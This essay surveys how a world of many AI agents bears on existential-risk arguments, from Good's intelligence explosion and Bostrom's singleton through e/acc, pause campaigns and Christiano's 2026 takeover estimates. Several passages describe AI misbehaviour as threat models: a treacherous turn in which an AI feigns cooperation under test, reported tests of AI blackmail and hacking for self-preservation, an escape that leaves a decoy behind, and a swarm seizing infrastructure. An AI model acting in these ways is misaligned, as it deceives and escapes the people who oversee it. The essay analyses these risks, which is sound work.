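# How a world of many AI agents changes the arguments about existential risk

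## The argument from a single superintelligent system

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's control over its future. The best-known argument for this risk concerns a single AI that becomes so much more capable than its rivals that its goals alone determine what happens to everyone else. The argument developed over about fifty years, mostly before capable AI existed. Companies now run many AIs from rival developers at the same time, in thousands of copies. Some steps of the argument still hold in these conditions, but others fail or need a new defence if no single system becomes dominant.

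Writers define "existential risk" differently. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, 2025) would reserve the term mainly for extinction, since most of the public dispute is about extinction. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (*AI Survival Stories*) also include near-extinction and a loss of autonomy so deep that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude a world where AIs hold political power but let people run their private lives. A wider definition suits a world of many AIs better, because such a world could go wrong in several ways that leave people alive but powerless.

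Two more terms recur throughout the debate. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, acting through tools and other software. A program that answers one question about a bug is not an agent in this sense. A program that reads the code, edits it, runs the tests and keeps going until they pass is one. Alignment is the degree to which an AI's aims match what its developers, its users or humanity want. (Those three can want different things, so an AI may be well aligned with its developer and badly aligned with everyone else.)

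### How the debate came to picture one machine

The argument's central mechanism comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The process is now usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each gain speeds up the next. Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything else after the first such machine, provided that it was "docile enough" to explain how they could control it. Many later quotations omit this condition, though Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes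 it.

Good had already thought about what would happen with more than one. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted there to be, sooner or later, a single such machine under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he expected the machines to meet at a summit conference and connect themselves into one. He also doubted that the count would mean much. Machines that communicated closely enough would make it "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". (The same essay guessed that all this would happen in 1978.)

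In 1962 Good recommended a single machine to avoid the danger of having several. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, later did much of the work of turning that recommendation into a forecast. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, reduced Good's idea of an intelligence explosion to the question of how much an AI's intelligence increases when the AI uses it to improve itself.

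He compares AI self-improvement to a nuclear pile. Let *k* be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. For AI, a *k* below 1 would mean a "fizzle". For example, if cognitive work *w* produces an improvement of only log(*w*), then feeding the improvement back in gives log(*w* + log(*w*)), then log(*w* + log(*w* + log(*w*))), and the sequence settles down almost at once. A *k* slightly above 1 would give "combustion", in which AI makes the world economy grow faster and faster, but no single AI contributes more than a tiny share of the progress. A *k* far above 1 gives the explosion, in which an AI rewrites its own software, buys or steals more computing power, and soon gets too far ahead for others to catch up.

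Small differences in *k* can have large effects. The first human-made pile, in Chicago in 1942, ran at a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, slowly enough for Enrico Fermi to shut it down. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrive late. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky uses the pile as an illustration and says he is not arguing by analogy. He is right not to, since the behavior of uranium is no evidence about the returns on thinking. His worry is that a process can look controllable right up to a threshold and then move too fast for anyone to respond.

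In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. A machine could be a singleton, but so could a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a moral code that enough people enforce on one another. Bostrom wanted a singleton mainly because it could solve global coordination problems such as arms races, but his main fear was that "all the eggs are in one basket". When an ordinary state goes bad, its neighbours can overtake or invade it, its people can leave, and better-run places supply an example. A bad singleton would lack these checks because it would have no neighbours. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, and named a decisive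 lead in AI as one way this could happen.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) combined these ideas and brought them to a wide readership. It compared humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Bostrom wrote that people have one advantage gorillas lacked, because they get to make the first move.

### The argument in four premises

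Stripped of its illustrations, the single-system argument runs as follows.

1. AI that is good enough at AI research improves itself quickly, because each gain speeds up the next.
2. The first AI to do this gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else.
3. Most final goals give a capable AI reasons to seek power and resources, and to resist shutdown.
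4. Alignment must therefore succeed at the first attempt, because nobody will be in a position to correct a failure.

If that one attempt fails, an existential catastrophe follows. The argument also assumes what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If so, a highly intelligent system would not necessarily have good will. It is also hard to write down the goal one wants. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and found that this included his food.

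The self-improvement premise does not require a single system. Yudkowsky posed the question for "a global population of AIs" as well as for a single one. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report largely by researchers at Google DeepMind, lists recursive improvement and a large collective of agents as two of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, and the routes can run in parallel. Genewein and colleagues question how long the acceleration could last. Exponential growth has a constant rate, whereas in hyperbolic growth the rate rises with the quantity that is growing, so on paper the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. The report calls sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, since friction usually bends such curves into an S long before that. Automated AI research has only just begun, and nobody knows where its curve would bend, whether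 one AI takes part or many.

The decisive-lead premise introduces the single system into the argument. In Yudkowsky's version, self-improvement can amplify a small lead. Suppose the leading project is seven days ahead of the next when its AI starts to improve itself, and the largest gains come late in the process. Those seven days could then become a technological gap large enough for the leader to shut down or restrict any competitor it chose.

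Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave rough figures for how large a jump that would take in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. A team with a budget of a billion dollars would still be smaller than the world's militaries if it became a thousand times more productive, and would have a modest share of world output if it became ten thousand times more productive. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump, especially one that surprised most of the world, would bring a decisive advantage. Short of that, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Output is a crude measure of power, since a small force with the right weapon can beat a large economy, but the exchange shows that the second premise depends heavily on a strong form of the first, in which improvement is fast relative to the gap between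 competitors.

The power-seeking premise is called instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals share many intermediate ones, because the same means are useful for nearly any goal. An AI that is switched off cannot cure a disease or count grains of sand, so either goal gives it a reason to stay on. The same reasoning applies to acquiring resources, becoming more capable and keeping its present goals.

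*Instrumental Divergence*, by Gallow, uses decision theory to test how far this follows from rationality alone, supposing that an agent's basic desires are random. Gallow found biases towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve one's present desires, or keep more options open later. Gallow found no general bias towards the rest of Bostrom's list, and judged the support for catastrophe as the default outcome to be weak at best. That seems a fair reading of what theory alone can show. But the goals of real AIs are not random, and training an AI to finish long tasks may give it a preference for staying on and gathering resources that decision theory alone does not predict.

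Nothing in instrumental convergence counts the agents. If it gives one AI a reason to seek power, it gives each of a million AIs the same reason. Company does change what the reason recommends. The essay *Paths to singleton* asks why the strong do not simply take everything from the weak today, and answers that conquest is expensive and that the most valuable thing the weak possess is often themselves, which conquest tends to ruin. An AI much stronger than its rivals might escape both limits, since it can copy itself onto whatever hardware it seizes. An AI among equals faces the old costs, and might do better by trading or by finding allies. (Whether people would like the alliances is another matter.)

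The single-attempt premise changes most, and it combines two ideas. The first is that tests may not reveal a bad goal. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, a passage of *Superintelligence* that circulates separately, describes a "treacherous turn": an AI cooperates while it is weak, more and more convincingly as it grows smarter, and strikes once it is strong enough that resistance would fail. Developers who watch it improve will conclude that smarter means safer, and for a long time they will be correct. This idea does not require a singleton, because any one of many agents could behave well under test for the same reason.

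The other idea, that a failure cannot be undone, depends on there being a single winner. A misaligned AI that dominates the world cannot be corrected, but one that exists alongside other powerful AIs might be, and it would be "strong enough to strike" only if it could defeat them too. Yudkowsky argued that in a local intelligence explosion the winner takes everything, so the leading project has to get alignment right. In a global one, where many AIs improve together, it already helps if only some of them are friendly to humans. Even one friendly AI among a million cooperating ones might secure a millionth of the universe for purposes humans find valuable, which he called "quite a lot of matter and energy".

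He added the condition that somebody must still have worked out how to build that one friendly AI before the whole population takes off. There is therefore still a deadline without a singleton, even if the stakes are no longer all-or-nothing. *Paths to singleton* suggests that a single ruler must have values fully compatible with human survival, and that little else may matter. But with many powerful agents, institutions that keep cooperation worthwhile for everyone, including humans, may matter more.

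### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, was the first to challenge the decisive-lead premise at length. He and Yudkowsky debated it on a blog in late 2008, and their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for a sudden takeoff.

Hanson began with an imaginary firm, UberTool, whose tools are unusually good at improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and plans to emerge suddenly and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He then gave a real case that came close. In 1962, Douglas Engelbart saw that computers could be used to build better computer tools, and he foresaw in detail what those tools would look like. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. The team was years ahead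 of everyone else but never came to dominate an industry. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson argued that no closed group can succeed this way because most tools need thousands of small insights beyond the few key ones, and the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

Hanson also listed factors that widen or narrow the gap between competitors. It widens when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when early wins help a competitor win again. It narrows when information leaks, standards are shared, or firms need one another's products. The form of life now on Earth seems to have wiped out every trace of any other, whereas farming and industry spread far more evenly. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily over time, which he found encouraging.

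Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added some of his own. He put the most weight on how quickly a competitor's output turns back into an input. He argued that Engelbart's team had better tools but the same brains, and that brains are what let humans take over the world. His 2013 report developed this point by contrasting two cases. China could grow faster than Australia because knowledge crosses borders and copying is easy, whereas chimpanzees never caught up with early humans because no human genetic improvement ever entered the chimpanzee gene pool. The dispute is still mainly about whether AI improvements spread between projects, as knowledge does between countries, or stay with the project that found them.

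Yudkowsky expected them to stay, mainly because he expected returns so large that a project that was even slightly late would lose, and partly because AI designs in 2013 differed so much that one project could hardly use another's code. He became less sure of the second reason because open-source chess programs had improved faster by sharing. This moved him "significantly" towards thinking that a whole ecology of AIs was at least not out of the question.

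Later evidence favours Hanson's view that progress comes from many small insights. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year for a decade. Most of that gain came from many incremental changes, with few breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer (the design behind today's language models). But human researchers, who publish and change jobs, did most of that work, and an AI doing the research inside one company need not do either.

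Even if Hanson was right in this argument, the future he expected would not be safe, and he and Yudkowsky disagreed less on this point than their heated exchange suggests. Hanson expected machine intelligence to make the world economy double every one to twelve months. Yudkowsky pointed out that people might have no part in such a boom, because newly discovered ways of thinking do not transfer to human brains. Humans could end up like a country whose laws keep out all investment, staying poor indefinitely while its neighbors grow rich. This could happen without any one AI dominating the others.

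### The picture in 2025

The two most widely read statements of the argument in 2025 still centred on a single winner, though both described that winner differently than earlier versions had.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as its AIs take over its research and each generation builds the next. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, trails by months. Hundreds of thousands of copies of OpenBrain's AI run at once, so in one sense the story has many agents, but the copies share aims and act as a bloc. In the darker of its two endings, the American and Chinese AIs strike a bargain, jointly design a successor that serves both their interests, and kill off humanity. This ending closely resembles the summit conference that Good described in 1962, except that Good's version ended happily.

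The scenario does not rely on one sudden leap. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, had already disputed the view that continuous progress, spread among many projects by trade and theft, rules out a single winner. Revisions since publication have changed the dates, not the claim that a lead in automated research could be decisive. In December 2025 the group that wrote the scenario released a new forecasting model, which put the full automation of coding roughly three years later than the group's earlier work had.

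*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, came out in September 2025. Its main argument, which has little to do with races between AIs, starts from the fact that developers grow modern AIs by training rather than designing them piece by piece, so nobody chooses the AIs' aims or can read them off. Those aims will match the intended ones only loosely, much as evolution selected for having descendants but produced people who enjoy sweeteners and use contraception. A superintelligence with such aims would want to use the world in ways that leave no room for people, and people would lose a conflict with it. Researchers can test methods of control only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, but the methods have to work the first time on one that is strong enough. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments must halt work on superintelligence everywhere.

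The book illustrates this with the story of one AI, Sable, but the conclusion does not strictly require Sable to be the only superintelligence. What matters is how far AI is ahead of humans. If several superintelligences arrive together and none of them values people, the outcome is much the same. The single attempt then covers a whole generation of AIs, and whether humanity gets a second chance depends on whether any of them would defend it. Yudkowsky and Soares do not appear to have softened the thesis since.

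Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne go further and drop the assumption of a single system. Their argument has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. It doesn't require one AI to become powerful first and dominate the rest, and they argue that even AIs of roughly human level could be a threat. They then describe four main ways humanity might survive. In the first, technical barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough. In the second, humanity bans the research, which would take worldwide agreement because AI development is a race that no single competitor can stop. In the third, powerful AIs have goals that keep them from destroying humanity. In the fourth, people reliably detect and disable the AIs whose goals would lead them to destroy humanity.

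The existence of many AIs is a weaker objection to this version, which never assumed there would be only one. But without a decisive lead to explain why AIs would win, its second premise needs other support. That premise rests on the claims that scarce resources and human plans to control AI will set powerful AIs at odds with people, and that ever more powerful AIs require ever more reliable safeguards, which people may be unable to build. Both claims are plausible, but neither shows that AIs in conflict with people would win if other AIs opposed them. None of the four stories describes people surviving because powerful AIs hold one another back. The closest is the story of detection and disabling, but there "we" detect and disable the AIs. Anyone who expects the presence of many AIs to keep people safe has to add a fifth story or explain how AIs would make human oversight reliable enough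 to count on.

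## What accelerationists and decelerationists concluded from it

Accelerationists want developers to build AI as fast as possible, with few restrictions, and decelerationists want them to slow, pause or stop work on the most capable systems. Many accelerationists don't accept the single-system argument. People who do accept it disagree about policy. Some want to halt work on superintelligence everywhere, while others want their own country to build it first.

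### Where the labels came from

Critics used the word "accelerationism" before any movement did. The theorist Benjamin Noys gave it its current sense around 2010, to attack the older idea that the way out of capitalism is to speed it up. *The Speed of Crisis* (Bohrer, 2022) traces that idea from Warwick University, where the philosopher Nick Land taught in the 1990s, to the white supremacists who later took it over.

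The AI accelerationist movement, called effective accelerationism or e/acc, began partly as a joke in a Twitter thread that Know Your Meme dates to 31 May 2022. The word "effective" mocks effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has paid for much of the research on AI risk. Mother Jones describes e/acc as a rejection of effective altruism. Heirs of the older accelerationism were unimpressed, and Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) dismisses e/acc as market optimism rebranded for the age of AI.

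The label "decelerationist" came from opponents of the people it describes. By July 2022 e/acc writers were answering "proponents of deceleration", and the word soon became "decel". Glasswings' *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) lists it with "doomer" as a way of dismissing anyone who questions the movement. Few of the people it describes use it for themselves. Most of them favour other technologies, including plenty of AI, and object only to the race for the most powerful systems.

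### What the accelerationists wrote

The e/acc manifestos of 2022 say surprisingly little about superintelligent machines. In the one that Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, quotes, the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped" and "going back is not an option". A fuller version came from Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. (Beff Jezos is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, whose identity *Forbes* revealed in late 2023.)

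Effective accelerationists (e/acc) argue from thermodynamics that matter tends to arrange itself to capture more free energy and turn it into entropy. Life does this by copying itself, intelligence by finding new resources, and markets by moving resources to the firms that make the most use of them. On this view, capitalism is a form of intelligence, and the purpose of e/acc is to speed it up.

Beff Jezos and bayeslord use Fisher's theorem from population genetics to argue against regulation. In the simplest version of the theorem, several varieties each grow at their own fixed rate *w*. As the faster ones take over, the average rate *W* rises at a speed equal to the variance of the rates: d*W*/d*t* = Var(*w*). More variety now therefore means faster improvement. The two argue that regulators reduce variety because they can control only what they can model, and their models of an economy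 are crude.

The equation is fine, but *w* measures only how fast something spreads. A market that selects for this will produce more of whatever spreads, whether or not people benefit. The *Notes* don't promise that people will benefit. They say e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and that minds will have to leave it behind to reach the stars. In a comment on the post, one reader imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe would like her nutrients back.

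The *Notes* expect many firms, states and AIs to compete. They describe no single winning AI, and they treat central control as the main danger. E/acc counted on a world of many actors from the start, even though much of its later argument with decelerationists was about a single AI.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote the movement's most widely read essays. *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023) argues that large companies and start-ups should build AI as fast as they can, that open-source AI should spread freely, and that safety rules would mostly protect incumbents from competition. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023) argues that slowing AI down causes deaths that AI would have prevented, and lists "existential risk" among bad ideas. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* describes Andreessen as trusting a "techno-capital machine" to lift everyone in an "upward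 spiral" as long as nobody constrains it.

Andreessen's June essay ends with a different argument, that the greatest risk of AI is that China achieves global dominance in it and the West does not. This claim has spread furthest outside Silicon Valley, because politicians can accept it without caring about the accelerationist arguments from thermodynamics.

### What the decelerationists wrote

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking every laboratory to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, names Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk among the signatories. The pause never happened, and Musk launched his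 own AI company that summer.

The letter's argument did not assume a single AI system. Its signatories blamed a race between laboratories and asked whether people should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The word "outnumber" implies many systems. The signatories also said that they were not asking for a pause on AI in general.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it and kept developing AI, so someone can agree about the danger without being a decelerationist.

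PauseAI, a volunteer movement that the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, calls for a pause without the six-month limit. It wants an international treaty, with an agency to enforce it, that halts training of the most powerful general systems until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Developers could continue to work on narrow tools.

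Instead of a pause of fixed length, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton as well as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, so the worry had spread well beyond computer science. The text doesn't specify who would judge whether a consensus exists, which makes it more a declaration than a draft law. The prohibition would apply equally to one superintelligence or many.

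### Three replies to the single-system argument

One reply is that superintelligence is far off or impossible. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who long led AI research at Meta, holds a moderate version of this view. He expects that systems will first be about as smart as a cat and that engineers will add guardrails at each step, much as they made jet engines safe over decades without a general theory of engine safety. Others go further and point to bottlenecks. Science, for example, already improves its own tools, but it uses exponentially more resources to keep its output growing at a steady rate.

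The "far off" part has become less plausible. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2020 the median forecast on the prediction platform Metaculus put the first general AI system in 2062. By April 2026 the forecast was 2032. LeCun's point about gradual progress holds up better, because it requires only enough time between steps for the guardrails to catch up. But it is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's promises, which depend on AI becoming extremely capable fairly soon.

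Others accept that AI may become very capable but deny that it will seek power. Andreessen argues that AI is math and code that people own and control. He says evolution never shaped it to fight for survival, so it has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. LeCun likewise attributes the wish to dominate to our past as a social species, and he sees no reason for engineers to build it into AI.

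This argument would answer the claim that intelligence brings ambition, but instrumental convergence requires only a goal, not a drive to dominate, and companies now sell AI agents because they pursue goals. Amadori and colleagues cite tests by Anthropic and by Palisade Research, an independent group, in which AI systems resorted to hacking or blackmail to preserve themselves. Researchers set up those situations, and the systems were not capable enough to get away with it. The tests therefore do not show that ordinary use will lead to a bid for power, but they do show that assuming such systems have no goals is a poor way to predict what they do.

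The remaining reply accepts that one system will win, and concludes that the right people must build it. Amadori and colleagues call this the dominance doctrine. On this view, once self-improvement has widened its lead, the leader develops cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, coordinated drone swarms, or defences good enough to end mutual nuclear deterrence. It can then stop every other AI programme by threat or force. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner sets out a gentler variant in *Situational Awareness* (2024), in which a coalition of democracies takes the lead and then negotiates with others to get them to hold back.

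Nothing in this disputes that AI improves itself quickly or that the first to do so gains a decisive strategic advantage. Its supporters even agree that a superintelligence with the wrong aims would be beyond anyone's power to control. They part from the decelerationists on one point, namely whether developers will solve the control problem in time. (Amadori and all three co-authors work at ControlAI or Conjecture, which campaign for limits on superintelligence, so they are not neutral. But on this point their account matches what the race's advocates have written themselves.)

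The two sides can draw opposite policies from the same scenario because they compare racing with different alternatives. If a rival will build superintelligence anyway, going first looks better whenever one's own side is at least as likely as the rival to keep control of it. If the alternative is that nobody builds it, even a 70% chance of keeping control is a terrible gamble. The dispute therefore depends heavily on whether countries could agree to stop and check that the others had done so. Supporters of racing mostly doubt that such an agreement is possible, while the decelerationists' programme depends on it.

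A democracy that won the race might not stay democratic, either. An engineer who hid a backdoor in the winning system could take over the country that built it, and whoever controlled the system would have little to fear from courts or voters. Amadori and colleagues call a sudden takeover of this kind a "snap coup".

### Andreessen against Yudkowsky, premise by premise

Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky have both discussed AI at length on Lex Fridman's podcast. In *Why They Disagree*, first released in December 2025, Truong, Puranam and Koçak used language models to identify exactly where guests like these disagree. They added the analysis of Andreessen and Yudkowsky in a September 2026 revision.

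The models reduce each conversation to its conclusions and the premises that support them, adding any steps an argument needs but the speaker left unsaid. They then label every premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. At each stage, two models work separately and a third makes the final decision. To compare an optimist with a pessimist, the models check whether one person could hold both conclusions. If not, they find the premises that conflict and test whether settling each conflict would make the other disagreements go away. A conflict that does not depend on any other is called a root.

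The models extracted two objections from Andreessen. The first is that arguments that AI could cause human extinction offer no testable hypothesis, which makes them closer to religion than to science. The second is that these arguments contradict themselves, since they imagine an AI capable enough to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule derails it. Yudkowsky's chain of argument describes how an AI escapes. Developers train AIs on computers connected to the internet. An AI that understands its situation and can find security flaws gets out, improves itself on less guarded machines, and leaves a decoy behind so that nobody notices.

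Truong and colleagues found four disagreements between accelerationists and decelerationists, and traced them to two basic ones, over whether the risk argument has any testable content and whether it is coherent. Andreessen and Yudkowsky's disagreement about testability leads them to differ over what counts as science, and their disagreement about coherence leads them to differ over how likely AI is to kill everyone.

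Each side has a point about testability. Researchers can't run an experiment on the last step of Yudkowsky's story, in which AI kills everyone, but they can and do test earlier steps, such as whether an AI deceives its operators or finds security holes. The charge that the story contradicts itself is weaker, because it applies to an AI that wants to obey but misunderstands its orders. Yudkowsky describes an AI that understands what people want but has different goals.

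Neither root of the disagreement between Andreessen and Yudkowsky depends on how many AIs there are. The number matters far more in another of the study's pairs, LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. One of the three roots of their disagreement is LeCun's claim that many groups will build AI at once, so good systems can deal with rogue ones. Yampolskiy answers that there is no second chance after extinction.

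Such exchanges were rare. In the study's catalogue of arguments about existential risk, the idea that rival AIs would keep one another in check appears in three chains of reasoning from two speakers, compared with fourteen chains from twelve speakers for the idea that a misaligned superintelligence would eliminate humanity.

Across all the guests, the models compared 9,182 pairs of opposed conclusions about existential risk and found a specific clash in 7,477 of them. The table compares the roots of these disagreements with the mix of premises the speakers used.

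| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from the premises used |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 40% | 29% |
| Forecast | 26% | 11% |
| Fact | 19% | 39% |
| Value judgement | 11% | 17% |
| Definition | 4% | 5% |

Truong and colleagues conclude that accelerationists and decelerationists mostly share the same values, but disagree about whether designers can foresee how a complex system will behave or whether important behaviour emerges that nobody planned.

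That is encouraging, because research can settle a causal question more easily than a moral one. But the method probably makes the agreement on values look larger than it is. In the first version of the study, speakers left more than 90% of the moral premises unsaid, so the models filled them in, usually with something like "humanity being destroyed is bad". Verdon, who was also a guest, co-wrote a manifesto that expresses no special attachment to biological humans. People on a podcast are also talking, often for three hours, rather than carefully setting out an argument.

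### Positions outside both camps

Some critics reject the goal that both camps share. Citation Needed points out that effective altruists who fear superintelligence still push for developing it, only more slowly. On this view, the two movements disagree about how fast to pursue a project that neither has asked the public about.

O'Neill and colleagues, who study economies that do not aim at growth, see the economy itself as the problem. They argue that if companies build AI in order to grow, AI will serve growth in ways that harm people, and that e/acc proposes to manage a twenty-first-century technology with an eighteenth-century market. They would treat AI as a commons, cap the resources it uses, and favor tools over autonomous agents. Their claim that developers would be training AI to pursue endless growth is imprecise, since no laboratory uses GDP as a training objective. But their worry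 about incentives does not depend on that claim, or on there being only one AI.

A larger group expects AI to replace people in many jobs without overturning states or markets. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known case for this view, and many economists hold some version of it. People in this group tend to find predictions of extinction and of boundless abundance equally exaggerated. Defensive accelerationists want to speed up protective technologies so that they arrive before dangerous ones.

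### Where people stood in late 2026

Prominent people's public estimates of the odds of an AI catastrophe vary widely. In a list that Amadori and colleagues reproduce from Wikipedia, Yudkowsky is above 95%, Hinton and Paul Christiano are at 50%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei is at 10 to 25%, and LeCun is at zero. These figures date from different years and answer somewhat different questions (Amodei's includes deliberate misuse), so their order is more informative than the exact numbers. Accelerationists have moved from writing essays to funding election campaigns. In August 2025 Andreessen's firm helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation.

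Christiano, who helped invent the standard way of training AI on human feedback and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave the Hinton Lectures over three nights in Toronto in November 2026. Christiano opened by saying that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them, including the American president, would be as helpless as a private citizen facing the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Hinton, speaking at the same event, said that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

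Several estimates then circulated, each for a different outcome. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, gives Christiano's estimate of about 10% for an actual takeover in the coming year. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, gives a one-in-three chance of an earlier step, that within a year, if nobody slows down, there will be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, adds a 50% chance that things end disastrously if companies press ahead as fast as they can.

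Christiano proposes that companies stop improving their algorithms now and resume once they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. In Patel's summary of the reasoning, China could otherwise steal the superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and American companies could not then slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. The argument shares the accelerationists' favourite premise, that a rival is close behind, but it supports a pause, because a rival that can steal the technology also benefits from the race to build it.

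The AI in this warning is a swarm of agents inside a single company. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) retells Christiano's scenario, in which the swarm gains control of the company and copies itself out, and billions of copies take over the internet's infrastructure and then the government. In 2014 Christiano had argued that only a very fast jump in capability would give one project that kind of power, and such a jump now looked plausible within months. The outcome depends heavily on whether billions of copies from one company would act as a single system, and whether AIs from other companies would stand in their way.

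## Kinds of many-agent world, and whether one system would overtake the rest

A world with many AI agents may still contain only one power. If a company runs a million copies of its best model and they all work towards the same goals, a rival in effect faces one very large opponent. Whether one system would overtake the rest therefore depends on whether the other agents are copies that share its goals or separate systems with goals of their own.

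Writers on the subject describe four main arrangements. A single developer may run many copies of one model. A few developers may each have a powerful system, with none able to dominate the others. In an open market, thousands of firms and individuals run agents that trade with one another. In patchwork AGI, many narrower agents working together produce a general intelligence that no single agent has. These arrangements overlap. Many of the agents in an open market are copies of a few companies' models, and one company could assemble a patchwork entirely from its own products.

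### Services, collectives and patchworks

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that AI would reach superhuman ability as a growing collection of services, which he called comprehensive AI services. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating text. Translating well may require a good deal of knowledge about chemistry or history, but it doesn't require money or allies.

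Building AI is a set of such tasks, including interpreting what a client wants, suggesting designs, testing them and upgrading the systems already in use. As AI takes over more of these tasks, AI technology improves faster and faster. This is Good's intelligence explosion, but it doesn't require any part of the system to rewrite itself. Drexler thought that agents that rewrote themselves would be harder to build and would offer customers almost nothing extra.

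Drexler also pointed out that a system of competing parts need not behave like one agent with one goal, even if every part is rational. That is correct, but it leaves open who owns the parts. A company that owned the services for building all other services could overtake the rest, just as a single AI system could. Drexler also expected powerful, widely available services to make dangerous agents easier to build.

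AI services have spread, but they are less specialised than Drexler suggested. A single language model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions, and developers adapt it to a particular job with further training or just a prompt. Companies also sell the same models as general-purpose agents, so customers evidently see more value in agents than Drexler did.

*AGIs as collectives* (Ngo 2020) started from the opposite assumption, that somebody does train a single generally intelligent AI. Its owners would have strong reasons to copy it, because copies do more work, and to connect the copies, because they could then share what they learn. The copies would be much alike, and each could take on any role. Ngo compared this collective to humanity as seen by chimpanzees. Humans took over the world because millions of them learned from one another, and no single human was clever enough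 to do it alone.

Ngo thought that a collective would probably pursue goals less single-mindedly than one AI of equal ability, since its members might have conflicting goals. But it could be harder to manage in other ways. It could reorganise itself, which is much easier than redesigning a brain, and developers trying to retrain it would struggle to work out which member deserved credit or blame for a joint result.

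*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers how a network of AI agents could become generally intelligent without anyone training a generally intelligent AI. In its example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. The first takes the request, hands out the work and puts the report together. The second finds market news and company filings, the third extracts the revenue and income figures, and the fourth writes and runs code to look for trends. A network with enough agents and enough different skills might be able to do any task that people routinely do. The paper calls this patchwork AGI.

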